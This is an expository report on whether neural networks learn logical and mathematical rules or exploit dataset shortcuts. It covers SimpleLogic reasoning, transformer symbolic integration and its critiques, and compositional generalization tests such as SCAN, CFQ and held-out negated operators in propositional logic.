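Averaged over all depths, the network trained on RP scores 88% on LP. That looks like a moderate loss, but at depth 6 the network is close to guessing. The network trained on LP scores 99.9% on LP problems of depth 2 but is close to guessing on RP problems of the same depth.

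An obvious remedy is to train on both RP and LP. A BERT trained this way scored 95.6% at depth 6 on new problems from the mixture. Zhang and colleagues then altered LP slightly so that provable statements tended to have more alternative proofs. On these problems the same network scored 80.3% at depth 3 and 55.2% at depth 6. Training on both had fixed the failures the group already knew about, but a small change to LP produced a new one. The group tested only one altered generator, so training on a much wider variety might still work, but they found no sign that adding generators was leading to a solution.

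### Why counting conditionals works

The counting shortcut from the start of the report works because an extra conditional can complete a proof but never undo one. Adding 20 random conditionals to problems that already have 20 can only raise the share of "yes" answers or leave it unchanged.

This argument does not depend on any particular dataset. Real generators also vary the number of statements and facts, so the rise need not be perfectly regular, but Zhang and colleagues found it in RP, in LP and under uniform sampling. In RP, the answer was "yes" for 49.9% of the problems with 38 conditionals and 92.7% of those with 80. In RAVEN, the designers had introduced the giveaway and could remove it, but this one follows from the logic, so avoiding it requires choosing problems deliberately. The exact relation between the number of conditionals and the answer differs between generators, so a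 network that has learned the odds in RP has the wrong odds for LP.

The number of facts works the same way. A less obvious example is the branching factor, which is the average number of statements per conditional, counting each fact as a conditional with one statement. The three-conditional problem from the start of the report has two facts and conditionals containing 3, 2 and 3 statements, so its branching factor is (2 + 8) / (2 + 3) = 2. Conditionals with more conditions are harder to satisfy, and in RP a higher branching factor goes with fewer "yes" answers. Other tasks have their own giveaways, such as how lopsided a formula's tree is, or traces of the method used to generate integration problems.

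### Balancing one count

To test whether BERT used the number of conditionals, Zhang and colleagues made a version of RP in which that number does not predict the answer. For each number of conditionals, they discarded problems with the more common answer until "yes" and "no" were equally frequent.

Done naively, this distorts the dataset. Of 2,322 problems with 80 conditionals, only 339 survive, while 6,822 of the 6,860 with 38 conditionals do. Large problems would almost vanish. To keep the mix of sizes as it was, one has to shrink every group by the same factor as the worst one. If a share *q* of a group has the rarer answer, balancing keeps 2*q* of it. The generator must therefore produce

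*k* = 1 / (2*q*)

times as many problems as the final dataset needs, with *q* taken from the most lopsided group. For 80 conditionals, *q* is 0.073 and *k* is almost 7. The group estimated that balancing everything up to 110 conditionals would take more than 100 times the data, or about 56 million problems. They settled for balancing up to 80, which covers 90% of RP and took 5.6 million problems and 20 hours on a 40-core machine.

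The next table gives the accuracy at depth 6, in percent.

| Training data | RP | Balanced RP | LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| Balanced RP | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

The network trained on ordinary RP lost 7.2 points when the count stopped being informative. Zhang and colleagues attribute the whole loss to reliance on the count, but part of it may be because the balanced problems are somewhat harder in themselves. The network trained on balanced data also did worse on them than on ordinary RP, by 2.6 points. The difference between the two networks is still clear, and the one trained on balanced data did better even on ordinary RP, where counting would have helped it.

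Balancing raised the score on LP from 57.3% to 68.1%, which is good evidence that the count had been lowering it. But the score was still almost 29 points below the same network's score on RP, so the count explains only a minor part of the failure.

### Balancing several counts at once

The natural next step would be to balance the other giveaways. Zhang and colleagues calculated what this would require for one combination of values in RP.

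| Problems with | Share of "yes" answers | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | at least 5.5 times |
| 15 facts and a branching factor of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | at least 20 times |
| 15 facts, the same branching factor and 58 conditionals | 99.1% | at least 55.6 times |

Together the three numbers nearly determine the answer, and each additional number multiplies the computation required. The figures are minimums because other combinations may be more lopsided. The group concluded that removing all such patterns at once is computationally infeasible, and that learning to reason from data is therefore difficult.

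Generating problems and throwing most of them away is wasteful, but choosing the query differently avoids much of the waste. In the three-conditional problem, B, C, E and F are provable and A and D are not. Asking "F?" or "D?" about the same facts and conditionals gives one problem with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". If a generator chooses with equal probability whether to ask about a provable or an unprovable statement, no property of the facts and conditionals alone can predict the answer. This balances the number of facts, the number of conditionals and the branching factor, and the generator only has to discard problems in which every statement is provable or none is.

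This does not remove patterns that involve the query. In the example, A is neither a fact nor the conclusion of any conditional, so a network can answer "no" to "A?" without any chaining. More generally, a statement is more likely to be provable if many conditionals lead to it than if few do. So Zhang and colleagues are probably right that nobody can list and remove every giveaway, even if their figures overstate how hard it is to remove the three they measured.

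### One pass or written steps

Whether this makes learning to reason difficult depends on what the data contain. The training data contained only problems and yes-or-no answers, with no intermediate results, and BERT had to carry out all the steps in a single pass through its layers.

In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with written steps. They trained a ten-layer transformer on RP problems, once with answers only and once with a full record of forward chaining before each answer. For a problem with the fact "frail" and the conditional "if frail then grumpy", the record lists the known facts, copies the conditional, adds "grumpy" as a new fact and restates all the known facts. With this record, the network only has to find one usable conditional at a time.

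When the network wrote out its steps, it scored 100% on RP and 99.9% on LP, which it had never seen in training. It did much worse on both when it answered directly. These scores are not directly comparable with BERT's, because the problems were smaller than the original ones, with at most 20 statements and 40 conditionals, and the generator used a coin toss to balance the answers. Both training methods used the same generator and architecture, so neither difference can explain the gap between them. Balancing the answers was also not enough to make the network do well when it answered directly.

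So the conclusion of Zhang and colleagues applies to a network that learns from answers alone and replies in one pass, but not to every way of learning from data. The rerun required somebody to know the algorithm and write a program that produces the steps, so the network was taught forward chaining and did not discover it.

György and colleagues also stress that 99.9% accuracy does not mean a network has learned the rule. On 2,048 test problems, it means about two errors, and even a perfect score is compatible with an error rate of around 0.15%. They prove that removing the last few errors can take a very large number of random examples. Suppose two candidate rules disagree on a random input with probability *p*. For at least one of the two, a learner given fewer than 1/(2*p*) examples has at least a one-in-four chance of failing to identify that rule when it is the correct one.

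Their example compares two binary numbers. One rule answers "yes" if the left number is greater than the right, and the other also answers "yes" if they are equal. For 20-digit binary numbers, the rules disagree on about one pair in a million, so the bound is 524,288 examples, even though both rules answer "yes" about half the time and the random examples are drawn from all possible pairs. A teacher who knows where the rules differ needs only one example with equal numbers to tell them apart. The same concern applies to RP and LP, because a generator that can produce every problem may still too rarely produce the ones that tell two rules apart.

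Even a transformer that starts with weights that solve a logic task exactly can lose that solution during further training on the same task by next-token prediction. György and colleagues cite this result from Van den Broeck, one of the researchers behind SimpleLogic.

Some networks can find useful steps without being shown them. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, But Only With the Right Data* (2026) studies reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer, on the task of following a chain of links. In one experiment, a transformer trained on problems of at most four steps learned to follow the chain link by link and solved every test problem, including those with up to eleven steps. The paper's theory requires enough easy problems in training. SimpleLogic is harder in one respect, since a conditional may have several conditions that all need proof.

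In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, Roy, M and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on SimpleLogic. They trained several small models to answer directly, using 40,000 problems of depth 0 to 7, and tested them up to depth 11. Average accuracy fell from about 90% on the shallowest problems to 50% on the deepest. Some of this drop may be due to the small number of training examples. GPT-5, a large language model that reasons in writing before it answers, got all 3,600 test problems right without any training on the task.

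Networks that write out their reasoning steps can still depend on the names in a problem. Claude Opus 4.1, another reasoning model of 2025, scored 93% on the problems in ordinary English and about 65% when Roy and colleagues replaced the words with random strings of characters, while GPT-5 stayed at 100%. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on RP-style problems with written forward chaining. These did well with familiar names, but the standard version failed when a problem contained even one name that was not in the training data.

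## Symbolic integration: how the way problems are made shapes the score

Integrating a function means finding another function whose derivative is the first one. The derivative of x² is 2x, so an integral of 2x is x². Adding a constant to an integral gives another correct one, so the examples below leave constants out. Differentiation follows a few mechanical rules, but integration is much harder. A full description of the Risch algorithm, the basis of modern integration software, takes more than 100 pages. An integral is usually easy to check by differentiating it and comparing the result with the original function.

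Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, trained a transformer to integrate and reported that it beat commercial mathematics software. Unlike SimpleLogic, an artificial task built to expose shortcuts, integration is a difficult task from real mathematics, but the scores still depended heavily on how the problems were generated.

### Three ways to make a problem

The transformer takes a function as a string of symbols and outputs the integral as another string, much as a translation program turns a French sentence into an English one. Both strings use prefix notation, which puts each operation before the numbers or expressions it applies to. For example, 2 + 3 × (5 + 2) becomes + 2 × 3 + 5 2, which needs no brackets.

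Training requires millions of functions paired with their integrals. Lample and Charton start with random expressions of up to 15 operations, built from x, whole numbers from −5 to 5, the four arithmetic operations and 15 functions such as sine, logarithm and square root. Three generators turn these expressions into pairs.

Forward generation takes the random expression as the problem and integrates it with SymPy, a mathematics program. If SymPy fails, the generator discards the problem.

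Backward generation uses the random expression as the answer and differentiates it to get the problem. Differentiation is fast and always works, so this method can produce problems that no software can integrate.

The third generator uses integration by parts to get new pairs from old ones. If *F* and *G* have derivatives *f* and *g*, then

∫*Fg* = *FG* − ∫*fG*.

If *F* = x and *G* = sin x, then *f* = 1 and *g* = cos x. When the dataset already contains sin x with its integral −cos x, the formula gives x sin x + cos x as the integral of x cos x.

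The table shows an example from each generator. Lengths are for the problem first and then the answer.

| Generator | Problem | Answer | Symbols in the example | Average tokens in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | cos⁻¹ x | x cos⁻¹ x − √(1 − x²) | 2 → 11 | 19 → 50 |
| Backward | x²(tan² x + 1) + 2x tan x + 1 | x² tan x + x | 19 → 8 | 70 → 21 |
| By parts | x cos x | x sin x + cos x | 4 → 7 | 18 → 26 |

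Forward problems tend to be short with long answers, and backward problems tend to be the reverse. They also differ in form. In the backward example, tan² x + 1, the derivative of tan x, appears alongside tan x itself, which strongly hints that the answer contains x² tan x. Backward generation also hardly ever produces simple problems such as x³ sin x, because the generator would have to produce that problem's exact 15-operation integral by chance.

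### Scores on familiar problems

Lample and Charton tested each model on 5,000 new problems from the generator that had produced its training data. The models' first answers were correct for 93.6% of the forward problems, 98.4% of the backward ones and 96.8% of those made by parts. The models can also produce a ranked list of candidates through beam search, which extends several promising partial answers at once. Counting a problem as solved if any of 50 candidates was correct raised the scores to 96.2%, 99.7% and 99.5%. The models could not have memorised all possible problems, since there are about 10³⁴ possible expressions and at most tens of millions of training examples from each generator.

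The comparison with other software used 500 backward problems. The transformer's first answer was correct for 98.4% of them, against 84.0% for Mathematica, 67.4% for Maple and 65.2% for Matlab. Mathematica had 30 seconds per problem, but more time would have made little difference. Even if it had solved every problem still running after three minutes, its score would have been 86.2%.

One problem that defeated Mathematica and Matlab was to integrate

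(16x³ − 42x² + 2x) / √(−16x⁸ + 112x⁷ − 204x⁶ + 28x⁵ − x⁴ + 1).

The expression under the root equals 1 − (4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²)², and the numerator is the derivative of the polynomial in brackets, so the answer is sin⁻¹(4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²). Mathematica found this answer after Lample and Charton rewrote the root in this form, whereas the transformer found it from the original expression.

### Training on one generator and testing on another

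Lample and Charton also tested each model on all three generators. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with 50 candidates.

| Training data | Forward problems | Backward problems | Problems made by parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2 | 17.2 | 88.9 |
| Backward | 27.5 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| All three | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

The model trained on backward problems solves almost all new backward problems but only 27.5% of forward ones, or 18.9% if only its first answer counts. It fails to integrate functions as simple as x⁵ sin x. These drops are larger than BERT's between the two logic generators, partly because guessing kept BERT's score near 50% but almost never solves an integration problem.

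Lample and Charton attribute the drop to length. A model trained on backward problems learns that integration shortens expressions, which is wrong for forward problems. They conclude that the drop is a consequence of how they made the data rather than a failure to generalise, and that more varied data can fix it. The last row of the table supports the claim about varied data. But the performance of a model that had learned to integrate would not depend on how a problem was made, so the drop is a failure to generalise even if its cause lies in the data. Length may also be only part of the cause, since forward and backward problems also differ in form and the experiment did not separate the two.

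The model trained on forward problems learned to do more than imitate SymPy. It solved some problems that SymPy could not, including the backward example in the first table, even though its training data contained only problems SymPy had solved. But SymPy solved more of the backward test problems overall, about 30% compared with the model's 17.2%.

### Davis's objections

Within days, the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a review, *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration* (2019). He called the result impressive but argued that the claim to outperform Mathematica needed heavy qualification.

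The main objection was that all 500 problems in the comparison came from backward generation, so they were long problems with short answers. In Davis's example, the answer is sin(sin(sin(sin x))), which has five symbols, and the problem is its derivative, a product of four cosines with 17 symbols. The makers of Mathematica had little reason to prepare for such problems. Lample and Charton left out forward problems because existing software had, by construction, solved them all, which would have made the comparison uninteresting. That is a fair reason, but it means the comparison covers only the kind of problem that suits the transformer best.

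Davis also listed problems that the test did not contain:

- **Problems that need simplifying first.** The function sin²(e^(e^x)) + cos²(e^(e^x)) looks frightening but always equals 1, so its integral is x. Backward generation and integration by parts cannot produce such a problem, and forward generation almost never would.
- **Factors in an unfamiliar order.** The derivative of a function nested three deep is a product of three factors. A program that differentiates will probably always write them in the same order, and the model may depend on it.
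- **Mixed problems.** No generator adds a typical forward problem to a typical backward one.
- **Problems with no answer.** Most complicated functions have no integral that ordinary functions can express. Mathematica gives up on these or runs out of time, while the transformer always writes something, and it is wrong.

Charton confirmed to Davis that the system did not simplify problems before integrating and so would have failed on the first kind. Davis thought this would be easy to fix, for example with a program that turns simple training problems into complicated equivalents. The objection about the order of factors was a conjecture that Davis had not tested.

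Later critics found overlap between the training and test data. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) describes a check that replaces every coefficient with the same placeholder, so that 3 cos x and 5 cos x become identical. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (Shafiq, England and Zaidi, 2026) reports that up to 74% of test expressions in the original data differ from a training expression only in a constant or a sign. A test problem with a near-duplicate in the training data is easier than a new one, though the model still has to work out the coefficients.

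### Small edits, sums and larger problems

Davis had argued from examples, while Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*. They used the model that Lample and Charton had trained on all three generators and released, testing it first on problems close to the training data and then on problems increasingly unlike it.

First they varied the coefficients in very simple functions, choosing whole numbers up to 100. Then they took held-out problems that the model had solved and multiplied them by a number or added a simple function to them. Finally they added solved problems together. The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so a model that uses this rule and can integrate two functions can also integrate their sum. The table gives failure rates in percent, and *k*, *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the numbers they varied.

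| Problem | First answer wrong | No correct answer among 10 | No correct answer among 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k*₁ ln(*k*₂x) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| *k*₁x⁴² | 45.5 | 6.1 | 0.0 |
| *k*₁ exp(*k*₂x) | 30.3 | 20.8 | 15.4 |
| *k*₁ cos(*k*₂x) | 28.2 | 20.7 | 10.6 |
| Solved problem times *k* | 16.3 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Solved problem plus ln x | 5.3 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Sum of two solved problems | 15.0 | 14.5 | 6.8 |
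| Sum of four solved problems | 79.2 | 69.0 | 52.5 |
| Sum of two solved powers of x | 84.9 | 72.4 | 70.8 |

The model correctly integrated 26x⁴² as (26/43)x⁴³, but its first answer for 88x⁴² was incorrectly 8x⁴³. It also solved 30 cos(39x) but failed on 17 cos(83x). Welleck and colleagues point out that integrating the logarithm only requires copying the coefficients into a fixed template, while the functions with high failure rates require division. The model had learned to divide by 2, as integrating *k*₁x requires, but could not reliably divide by 43.

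The coefficients were within the range of the training data, where 99.4% of positive whole numbers were between 1 and 100. Some of the larger coefficients may still have been rare, since we don't know how many of those numbers were close to 100. The exponents went higher, up to 1,000. The model integrated x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ correctly, but for their sum it gave x²⁰⁵/205. Unusual numbers alone can't explain this error, because the model handled each exponent correctly on its own. Length can't explain the failures on sums of held-out problems either, because Welleck and colleagues used only short problems to keep the sums within the lengths seen in training.

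Larger problems were harder still. The first answer was wrong on 1.6% of problems from the original generator with up to 15 operations, 10.7% with up to 20, and 59.2% with up to 35.

### An automated search for failures

Welleck and colleagues also wrote a program, SAGGA, that searches for failures automatically. It starts with a few seed problems, randomly changes parts of their formulas, runs the model on the new problems and saves those the model gets wrong. It then groups similar candidates and takes the next seeds from every group, which keeps the search from collecting many copies of one failure. In most settings it found 1,000 failures within three or four rounds of about four minutes each.

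The model fails on some surprisingly simple problems. The integral of the constant −104 is −104x, but the model wrote x² + 2x − (x + 25)², which simplifies to −48x − 625. It integrated −103 correctly, and it also solved 2x⁴² + 21 but not 2x⁴² + 22.

Other failures confirm Davis's point about problems with no answer. The integral of sin(4x)/x requires a special function that the training data did not contain, and xˣ has no known integral in closed form. The model answered both kinds of problem anyway. These failures are weak evidence about whether it had learned the rules of integration, since it could not have written a correct answer, but they matter to anyone who uses it. SAGGA searches for failures on purpose, so its results can't be used to estimate how common they are, but the failure rates in the table can, because they come from random samples.

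### A wrong answer first, or no correct answer at all

The table shows two kinds of failure. For *k*₁x⁴², the first answer was wrong almost half the time, but a correct one was always among the 50 candidates. For sums of two powers, about five in six problems with a wrong first answer had no correct answer among the 50.

A verifier, a program that checks answers, can fix the first kind of failure. Here SymPy differentiates each candidate and tests whether the result equals the integrand. With 500 candidates instead of one, the failure rate on *k*₁ exp(*k*₂x) fell from about 30% to 3%. But the correct answers were often near the bottom of the list. The model gave its first candidate an average probability of about 0.92 and its last about 0.0000035, so it assigned high probabilities to wrong answers.

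Among held-out forward problems where the model's first answer was wrong, the model rated the reference answer below that first answer in 91.6% of cases. In those cases, even a perfect search for the model's highest-rated answer would not have returned the reference answer.

Checking can be slow and is not fully reliable. For 3,000 sums of powers, SymPy took about five minutes to check one candidate per problem and over two hours to check up to 50. It sometimes fails to identify two expressions as equal, and Welleck and colleagues left out hyperbolic functions for this reason. When SymPy ran out of time, they counted the answer as correct, so the true failure rates may be higher, except for sums of held-out problems with 50 candidates, where they counted timeouts as failures. Still, differentiating a candidate integral checks it against the whole problem, whereas verifiers for some other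 tasks can accept a wrong rule.

The high scores of Lample and Charton's model were therefore real. On integration they depended little on the verifier, since first answers alone scored above 93%. With a verifier the model is also useful, because it finds integrals that Mathematica misses and a user can reject any answer that fails the check. But a general method of integration has to include the rules for constants and sums, and the model did not apply these reliably, even to problems whose parts it had solved.

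### Later work on the same weakness

One response is to let the network choose a method and leave the integration to conventional software. Maple has 13 integration methods and tries them one after another. Barket, England and Gerhard (2025), in *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms*, trained networks to predict which method gives the shortest result. A bad prediction leads to a needlessly long answer or a wasted attempt, but not to a wrong integral.

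They also changed the data. Two of their six generators start with an expression whose coefficients are letters, follow the steps of an integration algorithm to find which values make it integrable, and then fill in such values. This produces problem and answer pairs that the older generators miss, such as those where the two are about equally long. They replaced most numbers with placeholders because the exact value of a constant seldom affects which method is best.

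Their best model chose the optimal method for almost 90% of 70,000 held-out problems. The more informative test used problems that Maple's developers had collected for their own checks, none of which came from the six generators. An earlier network had lost so much accuracy on independent problems that the group could not call it better than Maple's own selection procedure. The new network, which reads expressions as trees, beat that procedure on the developers' problems.

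Researchers have also begun testing networks outside the training distribution on related tasks. *Enhancing Transformer Representations of Symbolic ODE Expressions* (2026) still trains on Lample and Charton's forward data but adds test sets with a different distribution of lengths. *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression* (2025) studies networks that find a formula to fit a set of numbers, and tests them on numbers outside the training range.

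*ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2025) tests large language models by expanding 100 university mathematics problems, 30 of them integrals, into 35,368 through controlled changes. One change adds letters, such as turning x²eˣ into x²e^(Fx), which needs the same method and one substitution. Another inserts expressions that equal 1, such as sin² + cos², much as Davis had suggested. The models' average success rate fell from 74.6% on the original problems to 46.8% on the full set.

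Part of this drop may come from the extra work that many changes create. A cleaner test replaces all the added letters with 1, making the problem mathematically equivalent to the original, and success rates still fell. The drop was smaller for the strongest models, and some language models solved altered problems that Mathematica, WolframAlpha and SymPy all failed to solve. Letting models run code helped the weaker ones but made no difference to the most advanced.

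## Holding out combinations of operators

Lample and Charton's model could integrate two functions and still fail on their sum. Its training data contained many sums, so this failure does not show what a network does with a combination absent from its training data. A more direct test holds a combination out of the training data but keeps each of its parts in. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026) defines such tests generally, requiring that each part occur in at least one training input and that the training and test sets share no inputs. A random split of a large dataset usually meets both conditions, so the difficulty of the test depends on which combinations the researchers hold out.

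### Random, length and combination splits

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, compared several splits of SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that a network must translate into actions. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. They tried 180 versions of recurrent networks. The table gives the accuracy of the best one on each split.

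| Split | Training data | Test data | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | Answers of up to 22 actions | Answers of 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| Combination | "Turn left" only on its own | "Turn left" in longer commands | 90.3% |
| Combination | "Jump" only on its own | "Jump" in longer commands | 1.2% |

The networks failed on long answers partly because they stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to produce an answer of the correct length, its accuracy rose to 60.2%.

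The gap between "turn left" and "jump" comes from the rest of the data. LTURN also occurs in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP occurs only in the answer to "jump". Lake and Baroni granted that a network might therefore lack evidence that jumping is the same kind of action as walking. Adding eight longer commands with "jump" to the training data raised accuracy to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) held out new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right". According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), this follow-up again found that the networks did not learn to combine words systematically.

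### Measuring how new the combinations are

Lake and Baroni chose the held-out words by hand. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues replaced this choice with a calculation in *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019). Their dataset, CFQ, contains 239,357 English questions that a network must translate into database queries. The training set might include "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test set might include "Who produced Inception?".

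They call the rules that generate the questions atoms, and combinations of these rules compounds. A good split has nearly the same mix of atoms in training and test but very different compounds. To measure the difference, they use

divergence = 1 − Σ *p*ₖ^α · *q*ₖ^(1−α),

where *p*ₖ and *q*ₖ are the shares of item *k* in the training and test data. For atoms α is 0.5, and for compounds it is 0.1, which gives more weight to whether a compound occurs in training at all than to how often. Suppose the test consists entirely of one compound that makes up 1% of the training data. The divergence is then 0.37 with α = 0.1 but 0.90 with α = 0.5.

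A transformer scored 98.5% on a random split of CFQ and 17.9% on splits with the largest achievable compound divergence, despite training on about 96,000 questions. Across many splits, compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length explained only 11% to 22%. Length splits are hard to interpret because they can also raise compound divergence. Splitting SCAN by answer length gives a compound divergence of 0.44, compared with 0.05 for a random split, so a network may fail because of new combinations as well as length.

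In *CTL++*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2022) reduced the problem to functions that each take one of eight symbols and return another. The input "d a b 3" means d(a(b(3))), and the answer is a single symbol. They divided the functions into two groups. In one version, training examples alternate between the groups and test examples stay within one group. Another version reverses this. In both, training includes every function on its own.

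A recurrent network that reads the input in both directions averaged 95% and 100% on the two versions, while a transformer averaged 21% and 75%. The transformer's 25 runs on the second version varied widely, and only a fifth of them exceeded 95%. In a failed run of another transformer variant, Csordás and colleagues found that the network represented the same symbol differently depending on which group's function had produced it. A function from the other group had never received the symbol in that form.

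### Finding values that make a formula true

SCAN and CFQ mix logical structure with English words. Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025), in *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, used formulas with at most five variables, a to e, and five operators:

- ¬ (not)
- ∧ (and)
- ∨ (or)
- ⊕ (xor), true if exactly one side is true
- ↔ (iff), true if both sides have the same value

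The network must write a satisfying assignment, a choice of truth values that makes the formula true. For ¬a ∧ (b ∨ c), one correct answer is "a 0 b 1", where 0 means false and 1 means true. This answer leaves out c because the formula is true whatever value c has. Langedijk and colleagues accept any satisfying assignment, even if it differs from the one in the dataset.

Their main network was a transformer with about 1.8 million weights. For comparison, they tried three other ways of reading the formula. The first was a transformer whose position codes describe the formula's tree, the diagram that shows which operator applies to what. The second was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and the third was a graph network, which passes information along the branches of the tree.

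### Defects in the inherited data

The formulas came from a dataset of one million that Hahn and colleagues published in 2021. Langedijk and colleagues found that its trees were lopsided, with an average of 2.7 symbols to the left of an operator and 5.5 to the right. All the two-sided operators in the dataset give the same result when their sides are swapped, so a mirrored formula has the same satisfying assignments as the original. A transformer trained on the original data nevertheless fell from 94.5% to 56.6% on mirrored formulas, and the version with tree positions fell from 93.7% to 68.5%. An ordinary test set would not have revealed this drop because its trees are lopsided in the same way.

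The group fixed the problem by randomly swapping the two sides in half of the cases. A transformer trained on the balanced data scored about 94.5% on both the original and the mirrored formulas.

Other defects remained. The dataset contains no double negations and no unsatisfiable formulas. Many formulas are also easy. On average, half of all complete assignments satisfy a given formula, and longer formulas are not necessarily harder. Each of the five variables can be true, false or absent, so there are only 3⁵ = 243 possible answers, or 242 without the empty one. A network can therefore get many formulas right by guessing or by solving only part of the formula.

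On new formulas from the balanced dataset, the transformer scored 94%, and the other three networks scored between 87% and 91%. On formulas longer than any in training, the transformer fell to 66% and the others fell to between 72% and 77%.

### Seven missing patterns

Langedijk and colleagues then made seven training sets, each without one pattern. The table describes the patterns, and its capital letters stand for any part of a formula.

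| Missing pattern | Form | Share of original training data | How they removed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not or | ¬(A ∨ B) | 41% | Rewrote it as ¬A ∧ ¬B |
| Not and | ¬(A ∧ B) | 41% | Rewrote it as ¬A ∨ ¬B |
| Not xor | ¬(A ⊕ B) | 25% | Rewrote it as A ↔ B |
| Not b | ¬b | 47% | Deleted the formulas |
| And with a negated left side | ¬A ∧ C | 52% | Swapped the sides, or wrote ¬(A ∨ B) if both were negated |
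| And xor | A ∧ (B ⊕ C) | 26% | Deleted the formulas |
| Iff not | A ↔ ¬B | 49% | Deleted the formulas |

Rewriting formulas has a big advantage over deleting them because it changes only the form of the inputs and keeps the training set the same size. Each new formula is logically equivalent to the old one, so the old answer is still correct. Deleting formulas shrinks the training set by up to half, so a low score after deletion could also come from having less data.

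The group also needed a test in which the missing pattern mattered. In a long random formula, a network can often ignore it. If the formula is an "or", for example, making one side true is enough, and the pattern may be on the other side. They therefore built 8,301 short formulas from templates. One template puts the pattern in place of *E* in

*E* ∨ (¬e ∧ e).

The right side is always false, so the only way to satisfy the formula is to satisfy *E*. Other templates use the pattern alone or place it under a different operator. Networks trained on all patterns scored at least 97.5% on this test, while random guessing would score 26%.

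### Negation fails on unseen operators

The next table gives the accuracy, in percent, of each network on template formulas that contain the pattern missing from its training data.

| Missing pattern | Transformer | Transformer with tree positions | LSTM | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not or | 18 | 15 | 25 | 22 |
| Not and | 35 | 69 | 70 | 84 |
| Not xor | 25 | 59 | 71 | 61 |
| Not b | 98 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
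| And with a negated left side | 100 | 100 | 81 | 100 |
| And xor | 97 | 89 | 92 | 76 |
| Iff not | 98 | 85 | 96 | 89 |

The transformer handled four of the seven missing patterns almost perfectly. It could negate b after training on formulas that applied "not" only to the other variables and to operators. The variable b itself still appeared in training, unlike the new names in other tests. But the transformer failed whenever the missing pattern was a negated operator. Its accuracy on formulas without the missing pattern stayed at 97% or higher, so it could still handle "not" and "or" in general.

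The simplest failure is easy to check by hand.

| a | b | a ∨ b | ¬(a ∨ b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The only correct answer for ¬(a ∨ b) is "a 0 b 0". No architecture trained without "not or" could solve this formula. The transformer with tree positions produced "a 1 b 0", which makes a ∨ b true and its negation false. For the same formula with e and c, the graph network produced "c 1", which is wrong for the same reason. The LSTM produced "e 0", which is also wrong because it leaves c open, and the formula is false if c is true.

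The other networks did much better than the standard transformer on "not and" and "not xor", but these patterns are easier to guess. For example, three of the four complete assignments satisfy ¬(e ∧ b). The standard transformer gave the only one that doesn't, "b 1 e 1".

### Did the network ignore the negation?

That answer is exactly what one would expect from a network that had read e ∧ b and skipped the "not". To test this explanation, Langedijk and colleagues deleted the negation from each formula, ran the network again and compared the two answers. They sorted the results into four groups:

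- The answer to the original formula was correct.
- The answer was wrong and stayed the same without the negation, so the network had ignored it.
- The answer was wrong and changed, but it still satisfied the formula without the negation, so the network may have ignored it.
- The answer was wrong in some other way.

Correct answers need their own group because one assignment can satisfy both versions of a larger formula, so a network that handles the negation properly may give the same answer for both.

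The standard transformer ignored the negation most often on all three negated operators, and the LSTM and graph network did so least often. Ignoring the negation also helps explain scores below the 26% expected from guessing. A network that skips a "not" in front of the whole formula is always wrong, because no assignment satisfies both a formula and its negation.

The group also considered that the network might swap the first two symbols of a formula. The network reads formulas in prefix notation, where ¬(a ∨ b) is "not or a b", so the swap would produce "or not a b", which means ¬a ∨ b. The explanation that the network ignores the negation fit the errors better.

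### Do the training data determine the rule?

Training examples that leave out "not or" do not strictly determine how to evaluate it. A function that follows ordinary logic everywhere except on "not or", where it drops the negation, fits every one of these examples. Ordinary logic is the only option left if one assumes that each operator symbol stands for the same operation on truth values wherever it occurs, but nothing in the training procedure forces a network to treat the symbols this way.

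Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, proposed a standard for when such a test is fair. The training data must show every operation applied to every possible combination of intermediate values, and they must also supply those values. One of their examples has eight sentences built from "if-then" (⇒), ¬ and ε, an operator that leaves a truth value unchanged. Four sentences are enough for training:

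- T ⇒ εF
- T ⇒ ¬F
- F ⇒ ¬T
- F ⇒ εT

The training examples cover all four pairs of inputs to ⇒ and both inputs to ¬ and ε. A learner that memorises these small tables can work out the unseen T ⇒ ¬T, because the tables give ¬T as F and T ⇒ F as F.

The data without "not or" meet only part of this standard. They still contain "not" applied to variables and to other operators, and "or" with many different inputs. But they never include the truth value of a part of a formula, and they include only assignments that satisfy the whole formula, so the network has to infer which ones don't. Some formulas make this possible. If (a ∨ b) ⊕ c comes with the answer "a 0 b 0 c 1", then a ∨ b must be false when a and b are both false, provided that ⊕ has its usual meaning.

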